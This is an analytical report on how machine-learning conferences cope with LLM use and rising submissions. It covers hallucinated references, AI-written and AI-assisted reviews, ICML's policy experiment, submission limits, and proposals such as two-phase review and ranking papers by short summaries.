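Part of this eightfold gap exists because GPTZero published only 100 of the hundreds of false references it said it had found. The rest may come from different standards. Russinovich and colleagues excluded small discrepancies such as a wrong year, but they counted real papers with substantially wrong author lists, and they called their cases "likely" hallucinations. Caution about automated checks is reasonable, because *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found that most suspicious references in the computing education literature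 were database mismatches, valid variants or ordinary mistakes. The share of NeurIPS 2025 papers with an invented reference is therefore at least about 1% and may be above 5%.

### Whether a false reference discredits a paper

The NeurIPS board told Goldman that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of LLMs, the papers' content was "not necessarily invalidated". Authors might, for example, have given an LLM a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. The board said working out the implications would take significantly more effort. Its statement did not mention correcting or withdrawing any papers.

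In its 2025 policy on LLMs, NeurIPS made authors responsible for the whole paper, including the references, and reserved the right to revoke a paper's publication status. The policy's example of a violation was using LLM-generated references without checking that they were correct, appropriate and real.

Jessica, a contributor to the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, argued in *Machine learning research is not serious research* that NeurIPS should treat invented references like invented experimental results. Authors cite earlier work to support their claims, so a false reference is false evidence, even if the rest of the paper is sound. Jessica accepted that honest mistakes happen. Just before a deadline, a friend had asked an LLM to reformat a correct reference list, and the LLM had added a nonexistent paper with the friend as a co-author. But machine-learning researchers know that LLMs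 make such errors, and Jessica thought that excusing them would tempt authors to keep taking the risk. Jessica cared less about whether the 2025 papers were corrected or retracted than about a clear warning for the future.

Ansari added that a false reference can waste the time of readers who look for it, and can credit real people with work they did not do.

The board's explanation fits at least one case. AutoSciDACT replied to GPTZero that one of its references had gone wrong when it was generated, and supplied the correct one. The intended paper exists and has the same first author as the faulty reference, but its title, other authors and preprint number are different. Ansari had used this reference as an example of total fabrication. Some of the other 65 may also be garbled versions of real papers, although nobody can tell how many without asking the authors.

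A false reference shows that no author checked that entry, so the rest of the paper deserves a closer check, but it does not make a proof wrong. The damage depends on the sentence it is cited for, as one commenter on Jessica's post pointed out, since many citations are formalities while others support part of the argument. Neither GPTZero nor Ansari looked at how the papers used the 100 references, so their work can't show how many of the papers' claims lost support.

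### Whether overload let them through

Shmatko and colleagues blamed a "submission tsunami" that had left reviewers "outnumbered and outgunned". But it is unclear whether reviewers with more time would have checked the references. The board said that NeurIPS had instructed reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations, but its reviewer guidelines do not mention hallucinations. Their only instruction about citations is to consider whether a paper cites relevant earlier work.

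Checking references by hand is also a poor use of reviewers' time. If a paper has 50 references and each takes a minute, checking them adds 50 minutes to a review that takes perhaps two to six hours, and four reviewers would each repeat the work. Russinovich and colleagues reported that one large automated scan cost about four cents per paper. At that price, NeurIPS could have checked all 21,575 submissions for about $860.

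Some of the false references may not have been in the papers when reviewers read them, because authors prepare a final version after acceptance. GPTZero's ICLR findings are better evidence about reviewers, since those papers were still under review. Three to five reviewers had missed each of the 50 references, and Ansari notes that some of the papers had average ratings of 8 out of 10.

False references have also become common outside conferences, where overloaded conference reviewers cannot be responsible. The librarian Tay cites an audit of 111 million references in papers on PubMed Central and on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host unreviewed preprints. It conservatively estimated that 146,932 references were hallucinated in 2025. Most of the rise came after LLMs became widespread. Journals are affected too. *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, by Naddaf and Quill, describes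 how Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who hunts for fabricated papers, learned that a dental journal had cited a work attributed to him that he did not recognise. Their analysis for Nature suggests that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 may contain invalid AI-generated references.

Fabricated citations also appeared at other computing conferences. *Testing Our Foundations* found at least one hallucinated reference in 2.3% of the papers at SIGCSE TS 2026, a computing education conference far from the centre of the AI boom. That is twice the share GPTZero found at NeurIPS. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found about 300 affected papers at six computational linguistics conferences, with a sharp rise in 2025. It suggested that tight deadlines and heavy workloads may keep reviewers from verifying citations, but had too little access to reviews to test this.

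The main cause of false references is therefore how authors use LLMs. Reviewer overload may have let a few more through, but the average NeurIPS reviewer apparently had no more papers in 2025 than in 2024. The lack of an automated check probably mattered more than overload.

### AI-written reviews at ICLR 2026

In 2025, NeurIPS let reviewers ask an LLM to explain a concept or to check the grammar and phrasing of their own reviews, but forbade them to share a submission or its code with any LLM. Because a review describes the paper, having an LLM check it can reveal confidential information, and NeurIPS warned reviewers not to leak such information by accident. According to a summary by the CSPaper user root, guidance sent to area chairs listed AI-generated reviews among the poor reviews for which reviewers could lose their own submissions.

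The best-known figures on AI-written reviews come from ICLR, which makes all its reviews public. In November 2025, Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University suspected that AI had written some of the reviews of his paper and asked for help on social media, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). He offered a bounty for an analysis, and Pangram took it up. Emi reported that 15,899 of about 75,800 reviews, or 21%, were fully AI-generated and that more than half showed some AI involvement.

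Pangram used a newer model to check the reviews than it used for the papers. The model sorts text into five levels, from fully human-written through three degrees of AI editing to fully AI-generated. As a control, Pangram ran the model on ICLR's 2022 reviews, which predate ChatGPT. It classed none of them as fully AI-generated and about 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited.

That control shows that the model rarely classifies unaided human writing as AI text, but not how well it distinguishes a review that an LLM invented from one that an LLM wrote up from a reviewer's own notes. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which the detectors often classed human reviews as AI-written after an LLM had polished them. So the 21% is good evidence that LLMs worded many reviews, but weaker evidence that they also supplied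 the opinions.

Emi argued that LLMs supplied opinions, because reviews with more AI text had higher scores, and editing alone should not raise scores. But reviewers chose whether to use an LLM, and those who did may have been more generous anyway or may have reviewed better papers.

ICLR responded that reviewers had to disclose their use of LLMs and were responsible for what they posted. It used detectors only to find reviews worth checking, and relied on area chairs and senior area chairs to identify the bad ones. Authors who received a review with false claims or invented references could send the evidence to the chairs confidentially. Reviewers who posted very poor reviews of this kind faced desk rejection of their own papers. The policy avoids punishing people based only on a detector's output, but it gives the chairs more work.

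### The ICML 2026 experiment

ICML tested the effect of LLM rules by setting two policies for main-track reviewers at its 2026 conference. The conservative policy banned LLMs from every stage of reviewing. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand the paper and related work and to polish their text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

For 29% of the papers, the authors insisted on the ban. Among reviewers, 16% preferred the ban, 34% preferred the permissive policy and half would accept either. Kim and colleagues took the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed the permissive policy and randomly moved a tenth of them to the ban.

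| | Ban | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average length of a review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Sampled reviews that Pangram classed as human-written | 58.8% | 37.0% |

The policy made almost no difference to scores, confidence or decisions, but reviews were about 7% longer where ICML allowed LLMs. In a second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned willing reviewers to one policy or the other and compared reviews of the same 940 papers. Scores were again nearly identical, and reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% longer. Area chairs in the first experiment rated reviews slightly higher under the permissive policy, but about half of that advantage disappeared after the researchers adjusted for length. Area chairs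 in the second experiment did not rate them higher.

These results are about rules, and many reviewers ignored the rules. That makes the effect of LLM use itself harder to see. Allowing for random variation, the permissive policy could have raised the average score by up to about 0.05 points. The share of reviews with AI text was about 22 percentage points higher under that policy. If AI text alone caused the difference in scores, a review containing it could have been more generous by up to about

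$$\frac{0.05}{0.22}\approx 0.23\ \text{points}$$

on ICML's six-point scale. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these two policies lead to similar decisions overall. It leaves room for a modest version of the bias Emi described, and it did not test what happens when reviewers hand over the whole job.

### Reviewers who broke the ban

Kim and colleagues surveyed reviewers anonymously after the review process ended. Of 732 who said they had reviewed under the ban, 165 (22.5%) admitted using an LLM. Of 425 under the permissive policy, 155 (36.5%) admitted at least one forbidden use, such as asking for the paper's strengths and weaknesses. Only about 7% of ICML's reviewers answered, and the best-rated reviewers were overrepresented, but weighting to correct for this barely changed the results. Reviewers may also have been reluctant to admit breaking the rules. Pangram classed only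 about half of a sample of reviews under the ban as human-written.

The survey provides the most direct evidence that workload contributes. Reviewers who acknowledged inappropriate or doubtful use often mentioned time pressure and too many reviews, and some said they had relied on an LLM more than they intended. Others were unsure what the rules allowed. Three-quarters of all reviewers who used an LLM said it saved them time.

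Overload is only a partial explanation. More than three-quarters of the reviewers under the ban said they had not used an LLM, and 61.7% of non-users who gave a reason cited the rules. Under the permissive policy, 91.5% used one. Many people will use a tool that saves time whether or not they are overwhelmed. Kim and colleagues compared some of the answers by career stage and reviewing experience, but not by the number of papers each person had to review, which would have been a better test of whether overload was the cause.

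ICML also looked for violations itself by putting hidden marks in the submission files that could leave traces in a review if someone gave the file to an LLM. A person checked every flagged review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reported 795 such reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed to the ban. Of these, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, drafted from among the authors, and ICML desk-rejected 497 papers connected with them, about 2% of all submissions.

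The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban at 1 in 10,000, but they acknowledged that the method was easy to get around and might catch only the most careless reviewers. About 11,000 reviewers worked under the ban. If 22.5% of those who were not caught had also used an LLM, ICML would have caught fewer than one in five of the rule-breakers.

Enforcing the ban also temporarily worsened the shortage of reviewers. ICML deleted the flagged reviews and removed 51 reviewers from its pool because more than half of their reviews had been flagged. Area chairs then had to find replacements. Some of the rejected papers already had a full set of reviews, so the work of reviewing them was wasted.

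AISTATS, a smaller conference, chose a milder penalty. It lowered the decision on a paper by one level if the paper's nominated reviewer had broken the conference's LLM rule, according to an email that a commenter quoted under Jessica's post. Fifteen papers went from poster acceptance to rejection.

### Reviews at NeurIPS 2025

The false references are in NeurIPS 2025's own papers, but the figures on AI-written reviews come from other conferences. Some NeurIPS reviewers almost certainly gave submissions to an LLM, given how many ICML reviewers did so after explicitly agreeing not to. The share who did so could be well below the rates at ICLR and ICML. NeurIPS reviews were due in early July 2025, months before ICLR's or ICML's, and LLM use was rising fast, judging by the AI text in submitted papers. ICLR also had different rules, which let reviewers use LLMs if they disclosed it.

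Outsiders can't repeat Pangram's full ICLR analysis for NeurIPS, because nearly all public NeurIPS reviews are of accepted papers. If AI-written reviews gave higher scores at NeurIPS too, they would be more common among accepted papers, and a scan of the public reviews would overstate their share of all reviews.

By 2026 NeurIPS had changed the rule. Its main-track handbook forbids sharing submissions with "any unsanctioned LLMs", which still allows the LLM that the conference offered some reviewers in its own experiment.

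## Limits on submissions and changes to the review process

Rules about LLMs do not reduce the amount of reviewing a conference has to do. If $N$ papers arrive and each takes $h$ hours to review, the total is

$$H=N\,h$$

so organisers can let in fewer papers or spend less time on each one. NeurIPS received 42% more papers in 2026 than in 2025. To keep its total hours level, it would have had to turn away 9,134 papers or cut the hours per paper by 30%. Most of the remedies that conferences adopted in 2026 save far less than that, and some add work.

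### ICLR's limits for 2027

ICLR's author guidelines for 2027 limit each author to 20 submissions, of which at most one can have no author who qualifies as a reciprocal reviewer. To qualify, a person needs one accepted paper at a listed venue, such as ICLR, NeurIPS, CVPR, AAAI or one of the main computational linguistics conferences. ICLR warned that it would desk-reject excess papers at random until every author was within both limits.

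The program chairs described the second limit as one for "new authors", but it depends on the whole team. A student with a qualified supervisor can submit 20 papers, while a team of experienced biologists can submit only one if none of them has published at a listed venue.

In a post about these policies, ICLR argued that a field with many more newcomers than experts may not have enough experts to review its papers. AI has made this worse, because people can now produce something that looks like a paper without being able to check its claims. The chairs expected the 20-paper limit to affect few people. Fewer than 0.2% of authors had exceeded it the year before, and none of them had more than 20 papers accepted. The limit is mainly meant to deter spam and to stop people from evading the other limit by adding a qualified colleague to dozens of papers. The chairs thought a much lower limit would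 be defensible, but they worried about junior researchers, who can't always control which papers their supervisor joins.

ICLR also publishes the authors' names on every paper after the decisions, which are due on 9 December 2026. It immediately names authors who withdraw a paper after the deadline. The chairs reasoned that people who ask others to spend time on a paper should be willing to be publicly associated with it, whatever the outcome. However, ICLR has had this policy for as long as it has had open reviews, and submissions have still risen sharply.

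The obvious objection to the new-author limit is that it penalises newcomers for a shortage they did not create. ICLR said it did not want to gate-keep, but admitted that the limit would hurt some good researchers, including established people from neighbouring fields and junior researchers with several good papers that earlier conferences had rejected after poor reviews. Such researchers have to choose one paper to submit, wait for another conference or find a qualified co-author.

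The limits also don't guarantee enough reviews for the papers they allow. A qualified author on each paper has to register for at least three reviews, and anyone with three or more papers has to write at least six. If a professor is the only qualified author on 20 papers, those papers need 60 reviews, at three each, but the professor only has to write six.

Other venues have adopted similar limits:

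| Venue | Limit on all papers | Further limit |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2027 | 20 per author | One paper without a qualified reviewer |
| CVPR 2027 | 25 per author | One paper without a qualified reviewer |
| ACL Rolling Review, from October 2026 | 20 per author in each round | Five as first author |

For 2027, CVPR kept its 2026 limit of 25 submissions per author and added the other limit. Its list of qualifying venues includes computer graphics conferences but not computational linguistics ones, so the same person can be a newcomer at CVPR and a qualified reviewer at ICLR. Very few first authors lead enough papers to reach the limit that ACL Rolling Review set on first-author papers, although it looks stricter because it applies to the people who usually do most of the work. At ICLR 2025, a limit of five first-author papers would have removed fewer than 50 of the 11,663 submissions.

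Preprint servers and journals have the same problem. On 1 October 2026, arXiv tightened its limit on how fast people can submit (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). It had received 40,363 papers in September, almost twice as many as in September 2024, and these had led to nearly 9,000 support tickets. Boboris called the new limit a stopgap. The journal TMLR (Transactions on Machine Learning Research) introduced yearly quotas for authors in June.

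ICLR's limits did not keep submissions down. In an October social media post, Hiemstra (2026) put the number for ICLR 2027 at 60,000, about three times the previous year's 19,525. The figure is unofficial, but it matches the Nature report that Arbuzov and colleagues cite. More papers might have arrived without the limits, but ICLR has not said how many it turned away.

### How much the limits would save

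Arbuzov and colleagues tested such limits in their simulation of conference reviewing. Each simulated paper has a quality $q$, and every reviewer $i$ sees that quality with a random error $\varepsilon_i$:

$$x_i=q+\varepsilon_i,\qquad q\sim N(0,1),\qquad \varepsilon_i\sim N(0,\,2.45)$$

Here $N(0,\,2.45)$ is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2.45. They chose that variance to match the 2014 NeurIPS experiment. If two committees each average three reviews, their averages correlate at

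$$\frac{1}{1+2.45/3}\approx 0.55$$

as they did in 2014. A second error, with a variance of 2.0, represents the chairs' choice of spotlights and orals. Arbuzov and colleagues fitted it to the 2021 experiment, in which the two committees agreed on very few of those papers.

They then compared the model with two results they had not used to fit it. In the simulation, a second committee accepts 50.5% of the papers the first one accepted, and the real committees came within two percentage points of that in both years. When the simulated committees choose spotlights and orals by average score alone, they agree on 24% of them, compared with about 25% for the real committees in 2021. The first match mainly supports the assumption that scores are roughly normal, because normally distributed scores can only produce an overlap of about half once the acceptance rate and the correlation of 0.55 are fixed.

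To test the submission limits, Arbuzov and colleagues gave each simulated author an ability that correlates at 0.5 with the quality of that author's papers. They ran three rounds of the conference so that some authors could earn an acceptance, which stands in for qualifying as a reviewer. They also tested two limits stricter than any conference has adopted.

| Limit | Papers submitted | Hours per paper written | Top 3% of papers accepted | Blocked papers led by the newest authors |
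|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6.0 | 91% | – |
| ICLR's new-author limit | 96.4% | 5.8 | 89% | 76% |
| Past acceptance required | 90.2% | 5.4 | 84% | 68% |
| Two papers per lead author | 75.6% | 4.5 | 89% | 29% |

ICLR's limit blocks 3.6% of papers and saves about 4% of the hours. ICLR's own data suggest these figures are roughly right. About 20% of its 2026 submissions had no reviewer among their authors, and about 40% of those, or 8% of all submissions, had authors with more than one such paper. If these authors had two each, the limit would remove half of these papers, or 4% of all submissions. It would remove more if they had three or four each, and ICLR expected papers without a reviewer to be much more common in 2027. Even so, a saving of 4% or 8% is small compared with a tripling of submissions.

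The simulation is less convincing about the quality of the blocked papers. In it, they are about as good as the others, because acceptance depends so much on luck that authors with a past acceptance are better than the rest by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. At ICLR, real papers without a reviewer had about half the usual acceptance rate. New authors in the simulation are as able as everyone else on average, which doesn't seem to be true at ICLR. The limit therefore probably blocks fewer good papers than the simulation suggests.

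The objection about newcomers still holds despite this criticism. The newest authors make up 29% of the simulated authors but lead 76% of the papers that ICLR's limit blocks. This is largely a result of the rule itself, because they cannot have a past acceptance.

The limit of two papers per lead author is the only one that saves a lot of work, about 24% of the hours. It affects prolific authors most and keeps about 6% of the top papers from reaching a reviewer. It assumes that authors know which of their papers are best. In the simulation, they judge their own work more accurately than a reviewer does, but real authors in 2021 were badly overconfident and often disagreed with their co-authors about which joint paper was better.

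### Early meta-reviews at NeurIPS 2026

NeurIPS set no such limits for 2026. It changed the work of area chairs (ACs) instead, asking each AC to write a first meta-review before the authors replied to the reviews. In its post for area chairs, NeurIPS expected these meta-reviews to fall into three groups:

| The AC's view of the paper | What the AC tells the authors |
|---|---|
| Heading for acceptance | There are no major concerns, only small corrections to make |
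| Could go either way (the most common case) | Which concerns they must resolve, and implicitly which they can ignore |
| Heading for rejection | What the serious flaws are, and that only a gross misunderstanding by the reviewers would change the outcome |

The pilot addresses a complaint from 2025, when some ACs rejected papers for reasons that the authors had no chance to answer. Under the main-track handbook, ACs were supposed to be ready to accept a paper if its authors successfully addressed every listed question. An AC who later relied on information outside the written reviews had to tell the authors what it was. The pilot also helps authors whose papers have no hope of acceptance, since the AC encourages them to revise and submit elsewhere instead of spending a week on a rebuttal.

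The extra work falls on area chairs, who were already short of time. According to the reviewing guidelines for the datasets track, which shared the main track's timetable, NeurIPS gave them from 13 to 22 July. At half an hour each, first meta-reviews for 30,709 papers would take about 15,000 hours. NeurIPS acknowledged the extra effort but hoped to save time later, because the discussion would be more focused and the final meta-review would often need only a quick edit. For a paper with four reviewers and an area chair, the five would have to save an average of six minutes each to make up for the half hour.

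The changes to the review process may not have shortened discussions or made decisions more consistent, and NeurIPS has not yet reported on either. In its July newsletter, NeurIPS (2026) had to clarify the timetable for replies and confirmed that authors could post several comments totalling more than 10,000 characters. An author could therefore ignore the area chair's advice and dispute every point, and the reviewers would still have to read it all.

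### Rejecting papers after two reviews

AAAI needs fewer reviews because chairs can reject weak papers early. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the process for AAAI's January 2026 conference. Every paper that entered full review got at least two human reviews in the first phase. Area chairs and senior committee members then chose which papers to promote to the second phase, where they received more reviews and the authors could respond.

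Suppose that a conference gets two reviews for every paper and two more for the share $p$ that it promotes. The average paper then needs

$$2+2p$$

reviews. If the conference promotes half of its papers, it needs three reviews per paper instead of four. That saves 25%, which is close to the 30% that NeurIPS would have needed in 2026.

Rejecting the lower half of submissions after two reviews would reduce the chance of acceptance for a paper at the top-10% mark by only about two percentage points, from roughly 70%, given the review noise that Arbuzov and colleagues estimated. Such a paper has a 12% chance of landing in the lower half, but a paper with two poor reviews would usually have failed with four as well. The chance for a paper right at the acceptance line would fall by about as much. These estimates assume that ACs follow the average score and that reviewers make independent mistakes.

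Two-phase review is hardest on authors whose papers are rejected, because they get two reviews instead of four and cannot correct a mistake in either. Rebuttals changed little overall in the 2021 experiment, so allowing them would change few decisions, but authors may still resent being unable to reply. AAAI also still had to recruit reviewers despite using two phases. It received more than 30,000 initial submissions, and its committee grew to over 28,000 people, nearly three times its size a year earlier.

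### AI reviews at AAAI-26

AAAI-26 also gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one AI-written review, clearly labelled and without a score or recommendation. Earlier work had shown that simply asking an LLM for a review gives poor results, so Biswas and colleagues built a system that examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The system could run code to check calculations and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The reviews took less than a day to produce and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered by donating computing credits.

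The organisers invited authors and committee members to rate both kinds of review on a scale from −2 to 2, and received 5,834 responses. The AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria. The largest differences were:

| Aspect of the review | Difference between AI and human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | AI better by 0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | AI better by 0.61 |
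| Suggesting improvements to the presentation | AI better by 0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to the research design | AI better by 0.49 |
| Thoroughness | AI better by 0.48 |
| Overemphasising minor issues | AI worse by 0.38 |
| Containing technical errors of its own | AI worse by 0.22 |

People chose whether to respond, and they knew which reviews came from AI. Ordinary reviewers supplied about 65% of the ratings of AI reviews, while authors supplied about 65% of the ratings of human reviews. Authors have more reason to be annoyed with human reviewers, and they favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, so the pooled differences may be somewhat too large.

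In written comments, the most common complaint was that AI reviews judged novelty and significance poorly. A separate test by Biswas and colleagues supports this. They had an LLM insert 783 flaws into published papers, and the review system caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for an LLM given a single prompt. The system found 76% of the flaws in correctness but only 45% of those in significance. They did not give the same papers to human reviewers, so the test can't show whether people would have done better, and it doesn't measure false alarms.

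The AI reviews did not reduce reviewing work, because AAAI used them in addition to the full set of human reviews. People also had to read them, and many found them too long. If two reviewers and an area chair each spent ten minutes on every AI review, the reading took about 11,500 hours. Only 13.8% of committee members who answered said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

Replacing one of four human reviews with an AI review would cut human reviewing by a quarter, but the pilot did not test this. The survey gives some reason for caution, since nearly half of the committee members thought the AI review had missed something a person would probably have caught. A similar share thought it had found something a person would have struggled to spot. A conference that made the replacement would therefore lose some of the points human reviewers raise, although the AI review would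 add others.

Other venues are following AAAI in adding AI to peer review without replacing human reviewers. In July 2026, TMLR began adding one AI review to each submission and restricted it to soundness, which suits what the AAAI system did best. AISTATS's *Call for Papers* for 2027 scheduled an AI review to reach authors with the human reviews in November. CVPR will use approved LLM tools at several stages of its 2027 process, but not to assign scores or make decisions, and authors cannot opt out.

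### The NeurIPS experiment with LLM assistance

NeurIPS tested a different arrangement in 2026, in which a person writes the review with an LLM's help. Under the plan for the experiment, also led by Biswas, software randomly assigns each of a participating reviewer's papers to one of three conditions: no LLM, free use of an LLM built into OpenReview, or use of that LLM with structured guidance. ACs then assess the reviews without knowing which condition applied. Reviewers and authors both have to consent.

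One person can review papers under different conditions, so differences between reviewers affect this comparison less than they affect Pangram's figures from ICLR. The organisers also record everything reviewers type into the LLM, so they can see whether people ask it to explain a proof or to write the review. ACs may still guess the condition from a review's style, or favour longer reviews, as some seem to have done at ICML.

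NeurIPS has not published any results, and it did not say in its plan whether it would measure how long each review takes. Without that measurement, the experiment could show whether LLM assistance makes reviews better or worse, but not whether it relieves overloaded reviewers.

Some conferences offer authors AI help before the deadline. In January 2026, ICML gave about 4,500 papers free feedback from Google's Paper Assistant Tool, usually within half an hour and visible only to the authors. ICLR (2026), which offered the tool that September, cited ICML's survey of users. Of the respondents with theoretical results, 35.4% said the tool had found a significant gap that took more than an hour to fix, and 31% of those with experiments had run new ones. The feedback may spare reviewers some obvious mistakes, but it does not reduce the number of papers and could increase it if authors become more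 confident about submitting.

### Credits for reviewing

Reviewers might do better work if they got something for it. Zhong (2026), in *Want Better ML Reviews?*, proposes a credit system called OpenReview Points, which several conferences would share. The following prices are Zhong's examples:

| Ways to earn points | Points | Ways to spend points | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an ordinary review | 1 | Skip a reviewing duty | 5 |
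| Write an emergency review | 2 | Exempt a co-author from reviewing | 10 |
| Be named an outstanding reviewer | 3 extra | Get another expert to review a disputed paper | 50 |
| | | Attend a conference free | 100 |

Someone who wrote 4.2 reviews, the NeurIPS 2025 average, at each of three conferences a year would earn about 13 points. Free registration would then take almost eight years to earn, so it would not motivate many people. Skipping a duty is a more realistic reward, since it requires only slightly more points than the average reviewer earns at one conference. Anyone who takes a break has already done the work, so reviewers gain flexibility and the conference loses few reviews overall.

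Credits would also allow smaller penalties. Zhong compares desk rejection to a felony charge, which is too harsh for a vague or careless review. A conference could instead deduct a few points, but someone, probably the area chairs, would have to judge thousands of mediocre reviews. Newcomers would start with no points, and conferences would lose some registration fees. The 50-point reward for an extra expert review is also odd, because it equals the reward for 50 ordinary reviews. Organisers would have to stop people from neglecting their normal reviews to compete for the expert ones.

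The scheme is still a proposal. If it worked, it would improve the supply and quality of reviews, but it wouldn't change how many reviews a conference needs.

### Ranking papers by short summaries

Arbuzov and colleagues argue that conferences should stop giving every paper the same full review. They propose three stages. In the first, an AI system screens every paper and returns the 20% it rates least ready because of unclear writing or basic errors of reasoning.

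In the second stage, AI drafts a short summary of the problem, idea, claimed result and evidence in every remaining paper, and the paper's authors correct it. One author from each submission serves as a "peer", who needs no previous publications. Peers rank sets of ten summaries from best to worst, and each summary appears in 20 different sets.

The top 30% of submissions go on to the third stage, where three peers review each paper in full. They check whether the paper does what its summary said it would, and papers with a confirmed flaw are removed. The final ranking combines these reviews with the earlier ranking, which counts for more.

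| Stage, per 1,000 submissions | Papers in | Papers out | Work | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI screening | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 AI checks | 0 |
| Ranking by summaries | 800 | 300 | 1,600 sets of ten, one hour each | 1,600 |
| Full review | 300 | 245 | 900 reviews, two hours each | 1,800 |

The total is 3.4 hours per submission, compared with 6 hours for three full reviews of every paper. For NeurIPS 2026, this would reduce reviewing time by 43%, from about 184,000 hours to 104,000, which would more than offset the growth in submissions since 2025. Each new paper also supplies a reviewer, so the number of reviewers grows with the number of submissions.

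These figures exclude the half hour that authors spend correcting each summary and are based on a peer needing only six minutes per summary. The saving disappears if peers take about 16 minutes, since a set of ten then takes more than two and a half hours. But the relative saving is larger if a full review takes six hours rather than two, because the staged process then needs 7 hours per paper, compared with 18.

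The staged process also chooses better papers in the simulation. The table shows what happens to papers ranked between the top 3% and the top 10%, which belong in the conference but are not the very best. It also shows how many accepted papers a second committee would accept again.

| Version of the simulation | Papers in the 3–10% band accepted | Accepted papers a second committee would accept |
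|---|---|---|
| Today's process | 74% | 50.5% |
| Staged process, as assumed | 95.5% | 72.6% |
| Ranking by summaries three times as noisy | 85.8% | 60.4% |
| All peer judgements six times as noisy | 74.2% | 50.5% |
| Part of the error shared by all readers | 81.5% | 56.5% |

The gain comes from averaging 20 judgements instead of three. But nobody has measured how well people judge papers from summaries. The main simulation assumes that a six-minute look at a summary is as noisy as a two-hour review of the paper, which is a bold assumption. In the stress tests, summaries could be much less informative and still work, provided that the 20 readers made different mistakes.

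They might well make the same ones, because they all read the same short text. An error in the summary, or a flaw that appears only in the full proof, misleads all 20. Let $s$ be the variance of this shared error. The average of 20 judgements is then no more accurate than the average of three full reviews when

$$s+\frac{2.45}{20}=\frac{2.45}{3}\qquad\text{or}\qquad s\approx 0.69$$

Quality has a variance of 1, so this happens if the impression a summary gives correlates with the paper's quality at about 0.77. Full reviews would still catch some overrated papers, but they could not rescue a good paper that had missed the top 30%. Arbuzov and colleagues tested shared errors, as the last row shows, but they assumed full reviews and summaries share them to the same extent.

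The best precedent that Arbuzov and colleagues cite comes from astronomy. Scientists who apply for time at the ALMA observatory each rank ten competing proposals at a time. Over five rounds and more than 8,000 proposals, the results followed the same broad trends as expert panels' judgements. But ALMA reviewers judge the proposal itself, which is short, while a summary of a machine-learning paper has to stand in for nine pages and possibly a long proof. A conference could measure how much this difference matters by having authors rank summaries of 1,000 papers alongside the normal reviews, without using the results for decisions. With 20 readers per paper, that would take about 2,000 hours.

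The simulation also defines quality as whatever readers' judgements have in common, because the 2014 and 2021 experiments measured only agreement. If every reader overrates fashionable topics, a fashionable paper counts as a good one. When Arbuzov and colleagues added a bias towards polished presentation, today's process accepted only 66% of papers in the 3–10% band, while the staged process's results hardly changed. But they had assumed that the fixed format of the summaries removes the bias entirely. They acknowledge that sorting summaries might favour work that is easy to explain and hard to dispute, which the model cannot test.

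The AI screening is optional, and dropping it raises the time needed only to 3.8 hours per paper. Screening may be more useful in practice than in the simulation, which contains no careless or fake submissions. In September 2026 TMLR reported on ten papers that it was about to desk-reject. One of its editors-in-chief had offered to talk to the authors, and most of them could not answer even simple questions about their submissions. Ten papers that an editor already distrusted are weak evidence of how common such submissions are, but a conference gains nothing from sending them to three reviewers. The AI may also reject good papers. To check for this, Arbuzov and colleagues would let a random 5% of the rejected papers continue to the next stage, about 300 papers at the scale of NeurIPS 2026.

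Most of the disadvantages would fall on authors. Seven in ten submissions, or about 21,500 papers at NeurIPS 2026, would get no written review from a person. Their authors would receive the AI's report and, if the paper passed the screening, its average place in the sets of ten. A student would learn very little about how to improve a paper from being told that it usually came sixth. ICLR's chairs count improving papers among the purposes of review. If authors who get no explanation submit the same paper elsewhere unchanged, reviewers at ICLR and ICML would have to spend some of the 80,000 hours that NeurIPS saves.
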